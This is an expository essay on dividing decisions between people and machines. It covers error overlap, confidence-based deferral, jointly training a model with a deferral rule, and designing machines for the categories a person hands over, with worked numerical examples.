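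A machine can make no errors on a sample and still make them on later cases. A machine with a true error rate of 1 per cent will get 100 cases in a row right 37 per cent of the time. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a language model tested on 1,218 prompts was wrong on 7.3 per cent of all its answers but on none of the 427 it was most confident about. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for that zero. A model with a true error rate of 0.7 per cent on such answers would get 427 in a row right about one time in twenty, and would make about 700 mistakes in 100,000.

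Even this calculation is too favourable if the researcher chooses the subset after seeing the errors. A researcher who moves down a ranking and stops just before the first mistake will find an error-free subset, unless the top case is wrong. The test is fair if the researcher chooses the cut-off on one set of cases and counts errors on another.

### When different errors help

A perfect assigner would give each case to a party that gets it right, whether human or machine, and so would fail only when both are wrong. If people and the machine each err on 10 per cent of cases, the assigner's error rate depends on how much their errors overlap. It is 10 per cent if they err on the same cases, 1 per cent if their errors are independent and zero if they never err on the same case.

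Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a short formula for the gain. Let $\Omega$ be the share of cases on which only the machine is wrong, $R$ the share on which only people are wrong, and $J$ the share on which both are. The machine's error rate is $\Omega + J$, the people's is $R + J$ and the perfect assigner's is $J$. Its gain over the better party is therefore

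$$\min(\Omega + J,\; R + J) - J = \min(\Omega, R).$$

Dividing cases between people and a machine can outperform both only if each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. If people are never right when the machine is wrong, $\Omega$ is zero and no assigner can improve on the machine.

Shi and colleagues measured these shares on 3,957 questions, most of them about the behaviour or factual accuracy of AI systems. They compared the majority answers of three online workers with those of Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives the same breakdown for 89 management research pitches, judged by a pair of specially trained language models and by a majority of senior experts. The table shows both sets of results alongside the invented cases.

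| Errors, in per cent of cases | Both wrong | Only people wrong | Only machine wrong | Better party alone | Perfect assigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, same cases | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Invented, independent | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Invented, never coincide | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 22.0 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 34.7 | 22.0 |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* | 22.5 | 36.0 | 14.6 | 37.1 | 22.5 |

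The experts were wrong on more than half the pitches, but they were right on 13 of the 33 that the models misjudged. A perfect assigner would have given those 13 to the experts.

People and machines tend to err on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent, partly because some cases are hard for everybody. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and those of language models, where 0 means no association and 1 means that both err on exactly the same cases. If a person and a model each erred on 10 per cent of cases with that correlation, both would be wrong on 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

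In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) also found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Replacing the person with another model would usually reduce the potential gain from dividing cases. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of two language models had a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, are especially likely to share mistakes.

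### What an assigner can predict

The perfect assigner's score also includes luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins are each right half the time. A perfect assigner would score 75 per cent, because at least one of them is right on three quarters of the questions, but nobody could know in advance which coin to follow.

A real assigner has only the information available before the decision. Call that information $z$, and let $h(z)$ and $m(z)$ be the chances that the person and the machine are wrong given $z$. If capacity is no obstacle, the lowest error rate the assigner can reach is

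$$E\big[\min(h(z), m(z))\big].$$

If $z$ is only the category of the case, this is the formula from the insurance example. More informative details can lower the error rate, but they can't be used to predict an expert's random lapses.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proved that an assigner with calibrated estimates divides cases optimally if and only if its information separates the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is. The assigner doesn't need to know either party's precise error rate. But assigning cases becomes harder when experts use facts that the assigner can't see.

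Suppose an assessor has met half the claimants before. She errs on 2 per cent of their claims and 18 per cent of the others, while the machine errs on 8 per cent of both. Her average is 10 per cent, so an assigner with no record of whom she has met gives every claim to the machine, and the error rate is 8 per cent. With that record, it could send her the claims from people she has met and give the machine the rest, which would lower the error rate to 5 per cent. The insurer might get most of this improvement by asking her which claimants she has met.

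### Predicting the errors of language models

Researchers have mostly tried to predict a language model's errors from its confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this successfully at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their model used a search engine to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with the most common one. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, the researchers used the majority answer of online workers instead.

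The model alone was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, the workers' majority on 80.6 per cent, and the divided system on 89.3 per cent. On the 280 sentences that went to people, their accuracy was 71.3 per cent and the model's was 60.5 per cent. The division worked because low confidence indicated likely errors, and because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on those sentences. The researchers chose one of the thresholds that performed best on the same data, which probably inflates the result slightly, although a range of other thresholds also beat the model alone.

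The method has worked less well on more varied questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, but dividing the work by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

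Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human answers, with several rules for choosing between person and machine. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better party alone. The perfect assigner gained 12.7 points with Sonnet.

Their results also show why calibration isn't enough. A model that is right 65 per cent of the time and reports 65 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. To be useful for choosing cases, confidence must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by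 chance. Agreement among the human raters scored 64 per cent on the same measure.

All three of these studies share an author, Rishub Jain, and used online workers rather than specialists. They are good evidence that confidence alone can be a poor guide, but they don't show how well an assigner would do with experienced doctors or assessors.

Other signals may work better for particular models. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) sends a question to a human expert when the model's written reasoning is long, since long reasoning tends to precede wrong answers. The signal was weaker for OpenAI's o3 than for the open models in the study. A method may therefore need testing again after the supplier replaces the model.

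An assigner can also learn directly from past errors. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a system that learns when to pass clinical texts from BERT, an older and smaller language model, to a newer one. Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms and is 1 for perfect work. On one set of texts, BERT scored 0.887 and the newer model 0.967. Passing 16.8 per cent of the texts to the newer model and leaving the rest to BERT gave 0.980. On another set, the newer model was much worse than BERT overall, but passing it selected texts still helped. Because both models were machines, the system never had to predict a person's mistakes.

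Practical systems often leave human error out of the comparison. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online retail that predicts when its automated methods are unreliable and sends those cases to people. The paper treats the reviewers' answers as correct, though it acknowledges that they can be inconsistent. In Raghu and colleagues' notation, this assumption sets $f$ to zero for every case. The system can keep a case from reviewers to save money, but not because they are more likely than the machine to get it wrong.

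## What if the machine is trained only for the cases it keeps?

Raghu and colleagues trained their network on every image before deciding which images it should keep. A developer who knew in advance which cases people would take could leave them out of training and fit the machine more closely to the rest. But the organisation chooses those cases by comparing people's errors with the machine's, and the machine's errors depend on which cases the developer trained it for, so the best subset and the best machine depend on each other.

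### A line through five points

A small regression with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. The machine must predict $y$ from a single feature $x$ with a straight line, and the loss is the squared distance from the right answer. The best line for all five cases is $y = 3x - 2$, and the best line for the first four is $y = x$.

| $x$ | Right answer $y$ | Line for all five | Squared error | Line for the first four | Squared error |
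|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

If the machine takes every case, its total squared error is 40. If a person takes the last case and the line stays the same, the machine's error falls to 24. If the developer also refits the line to the remaining four cases, the machine's error falls to 0. With or without refitting, the person's error on the last case must be added to the machine's.

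Suppose the person's squared error on that case is 20 and the machine's is 16. The triage score, human loss minus machine loss, then favours the machine. But giving the case to the person and refitting the line halves the total squared error, from 40 to 20. The triage score includes only the machine's error of 16 on the last case, and leaves out the 24 that the case adds by pulling the line away from the other four.

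The size of the machine's error on a case doesn't show whether the machine should give up that case, either. The line fitted to all five cases misses the fourth by as much as it misses the last. But if the person takes the fourth case instead of the last, the machine's error after refitting is about 17.

An organisation might train the machine, reassign the cases, retrain, and repeat until nothing changes. This can settle on a division with more error than necessary. Suppose the person's squared error would be 20 on every case. If the machine starts with the line fitted to all five cases, its squared error is below 20 on each, so it keeps them all and the total stays at 40. If it starts with the line fitted to the first four, the person keeps the last case and the total stays at 20. Retraining changes neither division, so an organisation that starts with the first would never reach the second.

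Specialising also increases the machine's error on cases sent to it by mistake. If the last case reaches the machine by accident, the squared error is 100 with the refitted line, compared with 16 before.

### Choosing the machine and the subset together

De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, put both choices into one optimisation problem. As before, $S$ is the set of cases for the machine and $T$ the set for people. Write $c_i$ for people's expected squared error on case $i$, $w$ for the machine's weights on the features $x_i$, and $n$ for the number of cases people have time for. The problem is

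$$\min_{w,\,T}\; \sum_{i \in T} c_i + \sum_{i \in S} \big[(y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \mu \lVert w \rVert^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| \le n.$$

The term with $\mu$ is the penalty that distinguishes ridge regression from ordinary regression. It discourages large weights, so the machine fits noise in the training data less closely.

Once $T$ is fixed, a standard formula gives the best $w$, so the hard part is choosing $T$. If the machine were fixed, the organisation could sort the cases by score. Here, each possible subset of cases has its own best line, so the machine's loss on a case depends on which other cases it keeps, and there are no fixed scores to sort by.

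De and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof uses a special case in which people never err, there is no penalty, and the right answers follow a linear rule exactly, except for at most $n$ corrupted ones. The best cases to give people are then the corrupted ones. Finding them is a robust regression problem that other researchers had already shown to be NP-hard.

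### Diminishing returns

Some subset problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately because they have diminishing returns. A function $F$ of a set is submodular if adding an item to a small set raises $F$ by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$F(A \cup \{k\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{k\}) - F(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } k \notin B.$$

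The area lit by a set of street lamps is an example, since a new lamp adds less where others already shine. If such a function also never falls as the set grows, adding the item that raises it most at each step guarantees at least a fixed share of the best possible result.

Giving cases to people can have increasing returns instead. If we add a second case with $x = 4$ and $y = 14$ to the invented data, the best line for all six cases has a squared error of 50. Removing one of the two cases at $x = 4$ and refitting the line lowers the error by 10, to 40. Removing the other as well lowers it by another 40, to 0. The second removal gains more because either case alone still pulls the line away from the other four.

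De and colleagues bounded how far the problem departs from diminishing returns. They wrote the logarithm of the total loss as $f(T) - g(T)$, where $f$ and $g$ are each the logarithm of a determinant. The matrix in $g$ uses only the features of the machine's cases, and the matrix in $f$ also uses the right answers and the human errors. Both functions are submodular if people's squared error on each case is below a fixed fraction of the squared right answer and the penalty $\mu$ is large enough. Their difference may not be submodular, but under these conditions, with the data scaled suitably, they showed that the gain from moving a case early is at least $1 - \alpha$ times the gain from moving it later, for some $\alpha$ below 1. Ordinary submodularity corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. In the six-case example, measured in squared error, the early gain is a quarter of the later one, so $\alpha$ must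 be at least 0.75.

Their greedy algorithm starts with the machine handling every case. For each case the machine still has, it calculates how far the total loss would fall if people took that case and the machine's weights were refitted to the remaining cases. It gives people the case that would reduce the loss most, and repeats this until they have $n$ cases.

The guaranteed share is $1/(1 + 1/(1-\alpha))$, which is one half when $\alpha = 0$ and one fifth when $\alpha = 0.75$. The theorem as printed applies this share to the negative logarithm of the loss. That quantity is negative under the paper's assumptions, so the greedy result would have to beat the optimum to meet the guarantee. The guarantee therefore makes sense only as a share of the best possible improvement.

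The six cases also show how the greedy method can go wrong. Suppose people never err and can take two cases, and the penalty is left out. Giving people the case at $x = 3$ cuts the error from 50 to 18.75, more than giving them any other single case, so the method does that first. It then gives them the case at $x = 2$ and finishes with an error of about 3.9. Giving them the two cases at $x = 4$ instead would have reduced the error to zero.

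Solving the problem on past cases doesn't determine who should take a new one, so De and colleagues trained a second model to predict from a case's features whether it belonged in $T$. The simplest version finds the most similar past case and assigns the new one the same way. This step fails if the features don't distinguish people's cases from the machine's, however good the subset was.

### From regression to classification

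*Classification Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes. The penalty is zero for a case far enough on the right side of the boundary, and it rises steadily as a case moves towards the boundary and past it. The joint problem is again NP-hard.

The objective here is to maximise $g(T) - c(T)$, where $g(T)$ is now the fall in the machine's total loss when people take the cases in $T$ and the developer refits the boundary to the rest. The term $c(T)$ is the sum of people's losses on the cases they take. Instead of $\alpha$, the analysis uses $\gamma$, a ratio of the summed gains from moving cases to people one at a time to the gain from moving them together. A submodular function has $\gamma = 1$. In the six-case regression, moving either case at $x = 4$ alone gains 10, while moving both gains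 50, so $\gamma$ is at most $20/50 = 0.4$.

De and colleagues used a "distorted" greedy algorithm that another group had developed. At each step it multiplies the machine's gain from losing a case by a weight, subtracts people's loss on that case, and picks the case with the highest result. The weight is below 1 at first and reaches 1 at the last step, so a case on which people do badly is less likely to be an early choice. If no case has a positive result, the algorithm moves none at that step, so it can leave some of people's capacity unused. If $T^*$ is the best subset, the result satisfies

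$$g(T) - c(T) \;\ge\; (1 - e^{-\gamma})\, g(T^*) - c(T^*).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this guarantees 63 per cent of the best subset's gain, minus all of that subset's human loss. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the share falls to 33 per cent. For the usual support vector machine, the proven minimum for $\gamma$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training cases, so the guarantee is very weak on a large data set.

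### Trials on tweets and retinal images

The algorithms did better in experiments than these guarantees suggest. For regression, De and colleagues used about 25,000 tweets, which three to five online annotators had scored for the severity of hate speech, and three sets of about 400 eye images. They compared the greedy algorithm with a version of Raghu and colleagues' method, which trains the machine on all the cases before dividing them between people and the machine. The greedy algorithm had a lower squared error at most levels of automation. Error stopped falling once people had about 30 per cent of the cases.

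In one example, the algorithm assigned a retinal image with yellow spots to people and an image without spots to the machine. Yellow spots often indicate drusen, which are deposits under the retina, but in this patient they came from diabetic retinopathy, and the correct drusen score was zero.

The data on human predictions in these experiments are weak. Each eye image had a score from only one expert, and that score served as the reference answer. The researchers therefore simulated the human predictions by drawing scores at random, with the reference score most likely. For the tweets, they used real annotators but compared each annotator's score with an average that included it, which makes people look more accurate than they were.

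In simulations where people were accurate on only some of the eye images, the team's error fell as people took more cases, then rose once they took more than they could judge accurately. The regression algorithm always assigns people as many cases as they have capacity for, so an organisation that adopted it would have to use separate data to find the number beyond which error rises.

The classification experiments used three sets of 373 to 705 eye images, again with simulated human scores. The simulated people misclassified 14 to 20 per cent of the images when working alone. When they took no more than a fifth of the images, the jointly trained system beat both people alone and full automation. It also beat two triage methods for most of the shares given to people. When the researchers made the simulated people less accurate, giving them cases no longer helped.

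### The rule for deferring to one expert

De and colleagues choose a subset of past cases, then train a separate model to extend that choice to new cases. In learning to defer, a developer trains the machine together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. For each past case, the training data contain its features, the reference answer and the expert's answer.

The ideal rule follows from Chow's if the constant cost of a rejection, $c$, is replaced by $h(x)$, the chance that the expert is wrong on a case with features $x$. The machine's best answer still has an expected loss of $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is right. It should therefore defer when $h(x)$ is smaller than that, or equivalently when

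$$1 - h(x) \;>\; \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

In words, it should defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the chance of the most probable answer.

An expert who sees only $x$ can never meet that condition. If she gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, she is right with probability $\sum_y q(y)\,p(y \mid x)$. This is a weighted average of the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that an expert needs information the model lacks in order to beat an ideal model. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with a certain kind of chest X-ray have pneumonia. A model that sees only the image can be right about at most 60 per cent of these patients, while a doctor who has also examined them might be right about 90 per cent.

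The deferral rule doesn't have the extra information either, as with the assessor who had met half the claimants. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this does no harm only if, for each $x$, the expert's accuracy is always above the machine's or always below it, whatever the hidden information is. Real machines also fall short of the ideal, so an expert can outperform them even without extra information.

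The circularity disappears with an ideal model, because the most probable answer is the best one for each case, no matter who decides the others. The problem in the five-point example arose because a straight line couldn't fit the last case without missing the rest. Training a machine only for the cases it keeps therefore matters most when the machine is simple or the data are scarce.

### A loss that a computer can minimise

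For a machine with answer $\hat y(x)$ and a deferral rule $r(x)$, equal to 1 when it defers, the team loss is the chance of a mistake by whoever decides:

$$E\big[(1 - r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x) \ne y\} + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{expert wrong}\}\big].$$

This loss is hard to minimise because it counts whole mistakes. Developers usually train a network by making many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. A small change usually alters none of the answers, so the count stays the same and developers can't tell which direction would reduce it. They therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions gives the ideal rule.

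In an early and influential 2018 paper, Madras and colleagues treated the machine and the expert as a mixture. During training, the system answers with some probability and defers otherwise, and its loss is the average of the machine's and the expert's losses, weighted by those probabilities. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) extended this loss to questions with several possible answers and proved that the extended loss isn't consistent. The extended loss measures the machine by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, but counts the expert's mistakes directly.

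The machine's loss is measured in cross-entropy and the expert's as an error rate, and the two scales don't match. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the ideal machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but its average cross-entropy is about 0.33. An expert who is wrong 20 per cent of the time would get the case, because 0.2 is less than 0.33, even though the machine is wrong less often. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with a large image network, the mismatch had the opposite effect. The network fitted its training images so closely that its cross-entropy went to zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, and the system learned never to defer to the expert.

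Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a probability $q_y$ to each ordinary answer and $q_\perp$ to deferring, all adding up to 1, and chooses the largest. The loss on a case with right answer $y$ is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}\{\text{expert right}\}\,\log q_\perp.$$

Averaged over cases with the same $x$, this is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight in the loss:

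$$q_y = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{2 - h(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{1 - h(x)}{2 - h(x)}.$$

The denominators are equal, so deferring has the largest probability exactly when $1 - h(x)$ exceeds every $p(y \mid x)$, which is the ideal rule. For example, if the two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 80 per cent of the time, the network outputs 0.39 and 0.17 for the answers and 0.44 for deferring, so it defers.

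Mozannar and Sontag compared this method, joint training, with training the machine and a model of the expert's errors separately, then giving each case to the machine or the expert, whichever was more likely to be right. On small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, accuracy was 70.1 per cent for joint training and 62.3 per cent for separate training. With real crowd workers' answers to the same kind of photographs, the figures were 96.3 and 95.1 per cent.

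On a hate-speech dataset of tweets with simulated moderators, separate and joint training were about equally accurate. But separate training produced a team that was less fair than either the machine or the moderator alone. The machine's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. This gap was 3 points for the moderator and 44.9 points for the team. Joint training didn't reduce the team's gap significantly, so an organisation has to check the combined system's errors for each group as well as its average error.

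### When the machine is too simple for the guarantee

Consistency guarantees nothing for a machine limited to straight boundaries. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations with two groups of cases, one of which the expert judged well, and their consistent loss did no better than separate training. They gained 6.4 percentage points only by changing the loss to ignore the correct answers on cases the expert got right, so that the machine could be fitted mainly to the other cases.

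In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed that the problem was general. They generated data on which a machine and a deferral rule, each with a straight boundary, could together make no mistakes. None of the earlier methods they tested found a pair with almost no mistakes. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate appreciably below one half, even when a perfect pair exists.

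The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only where the machine keeps the case and answers "yes". These cases form the overlap of two regions with straight boundaries, and learning such an overlap from examples is already known to be hard. Without an expert, finding one perfect straight boundary is easy.

Mozannar and colleagues then minimised the number of training mistakes exactly, using integer programming, which searches for the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers. For each case, $r_i$ is 1 if the expert takes it and $t_i$ is 1 if the machine would get it wrong. A machine mistake counts only if the machine decides, which gives the product $(1 - r_i)\,t_i$. Products of unknowns are hard for the solver to handle, but because both variables are 0 or 1, this product equals $\max(0,\, t_i - r_i)$, which linear constraints can express.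 Further constraints tie $r_i$ and $t_i$ to the two straight boundaries. An organisation can add its own constraints, such as a limit on the share of cases that go to the expert or equal error rates for two groups.

The method needs two yes-or-no variables for every training case, so it works only on data sets of moderate size. For larger ones, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a new surrogate:

$$-2\log\big(q_y + \mathbf{1}\{\text{expert right}\}\,q_\perp\big).$$

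When the expert is right, the system can bring the new loss to zero by giving the right answer, by deferring, or by any mixture of the two. The 2020 loss can't reach zero here, because it penalises a low probability for either the right answer or deferring, and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Training with it therefore keeps fitting the machine to cases that the expert will take. The new loss avoids this, and if the allowed machines and deferral rules include a perfect pair, minimising it finds one. However, it has local minima where training could get stuck, although this didn't happen in the paper's simulations with straight boundaries.

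In one simulation with 1,000 cases and no perfect pair, the lowest achievable error rate was 7.5 per cent. Integer programming reached 11.2 per cent, the new surrogate 17.8 and the 2020 surrogate 21.4. On real data, including chest X-rays and hate speech, the new surrogate was only about as good as the best earlier method for each task. Most of the machines in those tests were neural networks, and this result would be expected if flexible machines have less to gain from giving up cases.

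Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their surrogate was also consistent in the older sense, and they left open the problem of finding a loss with both properties. Later researchers took up the problem in *Realizable H-consistent and Bayes-consistent loss functions for learning to defer*, which is cited in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025).

All these methods assume the expert doesn't change. If she leaves, or her accuracy changes, the machine's training no longer matches the cases she handles well. The machine may also be poor at the cases it used to pass to her, like the line that missed the fifth point by 10, making it a bad substitute when she is away. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a second term to the loss that rewards the machine for getting each case right, including those it defers. The guarantee of finding a perfect pair then no longer holds, so they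 set the threshold for deferring by checking the team's accuracy on separate cases.

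## Which whole categories should the machine take?

A deferral rule scores one case at a time, and a developer needs records of the expert's answers to train it. In many organisations, a person assigns the work instead. An assessor identifies what kind of claim she has, then either decides it herself or hands it to the machine. She treats claims she can't tell apart the same way, so in effect she hands over whole categories. A developer who can work out which categories she will hand over can design the machine for those and ignore the rest.

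### Two ways of grouping the same cases

Greenwood, Levy, Barocas, Heidari and Kleinberg (2025) built a mathematical model of this problem. Each case has several features, and the person sees some while the machine sees others. For example, someone who shops through a software agent knows her own preferences, while the agent can observe market trends. Cases that look the same to the person form a category. Cases that look the same to the machine also form categories, which cut across the person's.

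When a case arrives, the person sees which of her categories it belongs to. She hands it over if the machine's expected loss in that category is lower than her own. Otherwise she decides it herself, giving the same answer to every case in the category. After a handover, the machine sorts the case into one of its own categories and gives the answer its designer chose for that category. The person and the machine can't share information about the case.

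Loss is the squared distance from the right answer. If someone must give a single answer to a whole set of cases, the best choice is the average of the right answers, and the expected loss is then their variance. The person's loss in a category $C$, written $\ell_H(C)$, is therefore the variance of the right answers within it. Write $\ell_M(C)$ for the machine's loss there and $P(C)$ for the category's share of all cases. The team loss is

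$$\sum_C P(C)\,\min\{\ell_H(C),\ \ell_M(C)\}.$$

The insurer in the claims example used the same formula, but its machine had a fixed error rate in each category. Here the designer chooses the machine's answers, and that choice also determines which categories people hand over.

Greenwood and colleagues assume that the person knows in which categories the machine would do better, perhaps from experience. They also assume that the designer knows the right answers and how the person and the machine each group the cases. Most of the results also hold if the person groups cases out of habit or because a rule requires it, rather than because she lacks information.

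Nalisnick and colleagues found that the more expertise a person has, the more finely a deferral rule must distinguish between cases. Letting the person assign the work avoids this difficulty because she can use every distinction she can make, though not those that only the machine can make.

### A grid of sixteen cases

Greenwood and colleagues illustrate the model with four human categories, C1 to C4, and four machine categories, K1 to K4. Each of the sixteen combinations contains one case, and all are equally common. The numbers below are theirs, but the insurance story is invented. An insurer must set payments in hundreds of pounds. The assessor knows the type of policy, which gives the row, and the machine receives the type of building, which gives the column. Policies in C3 pay 4,000 pounds whatever the type of building.

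| | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Person's answer | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| C2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| C3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |

The assessor is always right in C3. In the other rows she answers 12, the row's average, which is never right. If she decides every case, the average loss is 204.

A designer who ignores the assessor would set the machine's answer in each column to the average of the column's four right answers. A designer who expects her to keep C3 would average only the other three rows. The table compares the two machines.

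| | Machine built for all four categories | Machine built for C1, C2 and C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in K1, K2, K3, K4 | 14, 12, 40, 10 | 5.33, 2.67, 40, 0 |
| Loss in C1 | 70 | 3.56 |
| Loss in C2 | 78 | 14.22 |
| Loss in C3 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Loss in C4 | 70 | 3.56 |
| Average loss if the machine decides everything | 202 | 268 |
| Team loss | 54.5 | 5.33 |

With either machine, the assessor hands over C1, C2 and C4 and keeps C3. The team loss is $(70 + 78 + 0 + 70)/4 = 54.5$ with the first machine and 5.33 with the second, less than a tenth as much.

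Column K4 shows where the improvement comes from. The right answers there are 0, 0, 40 and 0. The first machine doesn't have the row as an input, so it outputs the average, 10, every time and is wrong on all four. The 40 belongs to C3, which the assessor never hands over, so a case the machine won't receive makes it wrong on the other three. Without C3, the right answer in K4 is always 0. In the five-point example, one case likewise pulled the line away from the other four.

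The second machine still has no access to the type of policy. But it receives only the cases that the assessor hands over, so its designer knows that none of them are from C3. The handover therefore gives the machine some of the assessor's information.

On its own, the second machine would have a higher average loss than the first (268 compared with 202), so an insurer that tested both on a random sample of all its claims would buy the wrong one.

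### Choosing the retained categories

Let $R$ be the set of retained categories, the ones the designer builds the machine to handle. The best machine for a given $R$ answers, in each column, with the average of the right answers in the retained rows. Its loss is then the variance of those answers. Greenwood and colleagues show that designing the best machine amounts to choosing the $R$ that minimises

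$$\sum_{C \notin R} P(C)\,\mathrm{Var}(y \mid C) \;+\; \sum_{K} P(K \cap R)\,\mathrm{Var}(y \mid K \cap R),$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $K \cap R$ contains the cases in machine category $K$ that also belong to a retained category. The first sum is the person's loss on the categories the machine yields to her. The second is the machine's loss on the categories it retains.

In this formula the designer chooses $R$, but in the model the person decides what to hand over. The two choices agree at the minimum. If the person did better than the machine in a retained category, moving that category to her would lower the total even before the designer adjusted the machine, so $R$ couldn't have been the best set. The same argument applies to a yielded category in which the machine did better. Apart from ties, the designer therefore doesn't need to tell the person which categories to hand over,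 as long as she compares the losses correctly.

In the grid, yielding C3 adds nothing to the first sum. The retained answers are 8, 0 and 8 in K1 and 0, 8 and 0 in K2, so each of these columns has a variance of 14.22. The retained answers in K3 and K4 do not vary. Each column's retained cases make up three sixteenths of the total, so the second sum is $2 \times \tfrac{3}{16} \times 14.22 = 5.33$.

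The designer could also yield C2 to the assessor. The two remaining categories have identical rows, so the machine would make no errors. But the assessor would decide C2 with a loss of 272, raising the team loss to 68. Yielding a category makes sense when the person's loss on it is low, or when its right answers differ so much from those of the other categories that the machine must do worse on them to accommodate it.

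The model leaves out any effect of specialisation on trust. However, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people follow a machine's advice less if it contradicts them on decisions they feel confident about.

### How much a general machine can cost

The gap between the two designs has no upper limit, as an example with two human categories and two machine categories shows. All four combinations are equally common. The right answers are 0 and 1 in the first human category and 0 and 41 in the second. Greenwood and colleagues use a general number $N$ in place of 41.

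A machine built for both categories answers 0 in the first column and 21, the average of 1 and 41, in the second, for a loss of 200 in each category. The person keeps the first category, where her loss is 0.25, and hands over the second, where hers would be 420. The team loss is about 100. A machine built only for the second category answers 0 and 41 and makes no errors there. The person still keeps the first category, and the team loss is 0.125. As $N$ grows, the team loss with the first machine rises roughly in proportion to $N^2$, while the team loss with the second stays at 0.125.

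With two categories on each side, the best set has a simple formula. Shifting or rescaling all the answers doesn't change which set is best, so the first category's answers can be fixed at 0 and 1, as long as they differ. If the second category's answers are $a$ and $b$, the lowest possible team loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\min\{1,\ (a-b)^2,\ a^2 + (b-1)^2\}.$$

The value 1 is for a machine that takes only the second category, $(a-b)^2$ is for one that takes only the first, and $a^2 + (b-1)^2$ is for one that takes both. A machine that takes both is best only when the two categories need similar answers in each column.

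Even here, the best set can change in unexpected ways. For example, with $a$ fixed at 0, the machine should retain only the second category as $b$ rises from $-2$ to $-1$, only the first from $-1$ to 0.5, both from 0.5 to 2, and only the second again from 2 to 3. A designer therefore can't assume that a small change in the right answers requires only a small change in the machine.

### When the best set is hard to find

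With 4 categories, there are 16 sets to compare. With 20 categories, there are about a million, which a computer can still check one by one. But if the person distinguishes cases by 10 yes-or-no features, she has 1,024 categories and $2^{1024}$ possible sets.

Greenwood and colleagues proved that finding the best machine is NP-hard in general. They showed that a fast method for finding it could also find the largest clique in a network, where a clique is a group of points that are all directly linked to one another. Finding the largest clique is known to be NP-hard, even when every point has the same number of links.

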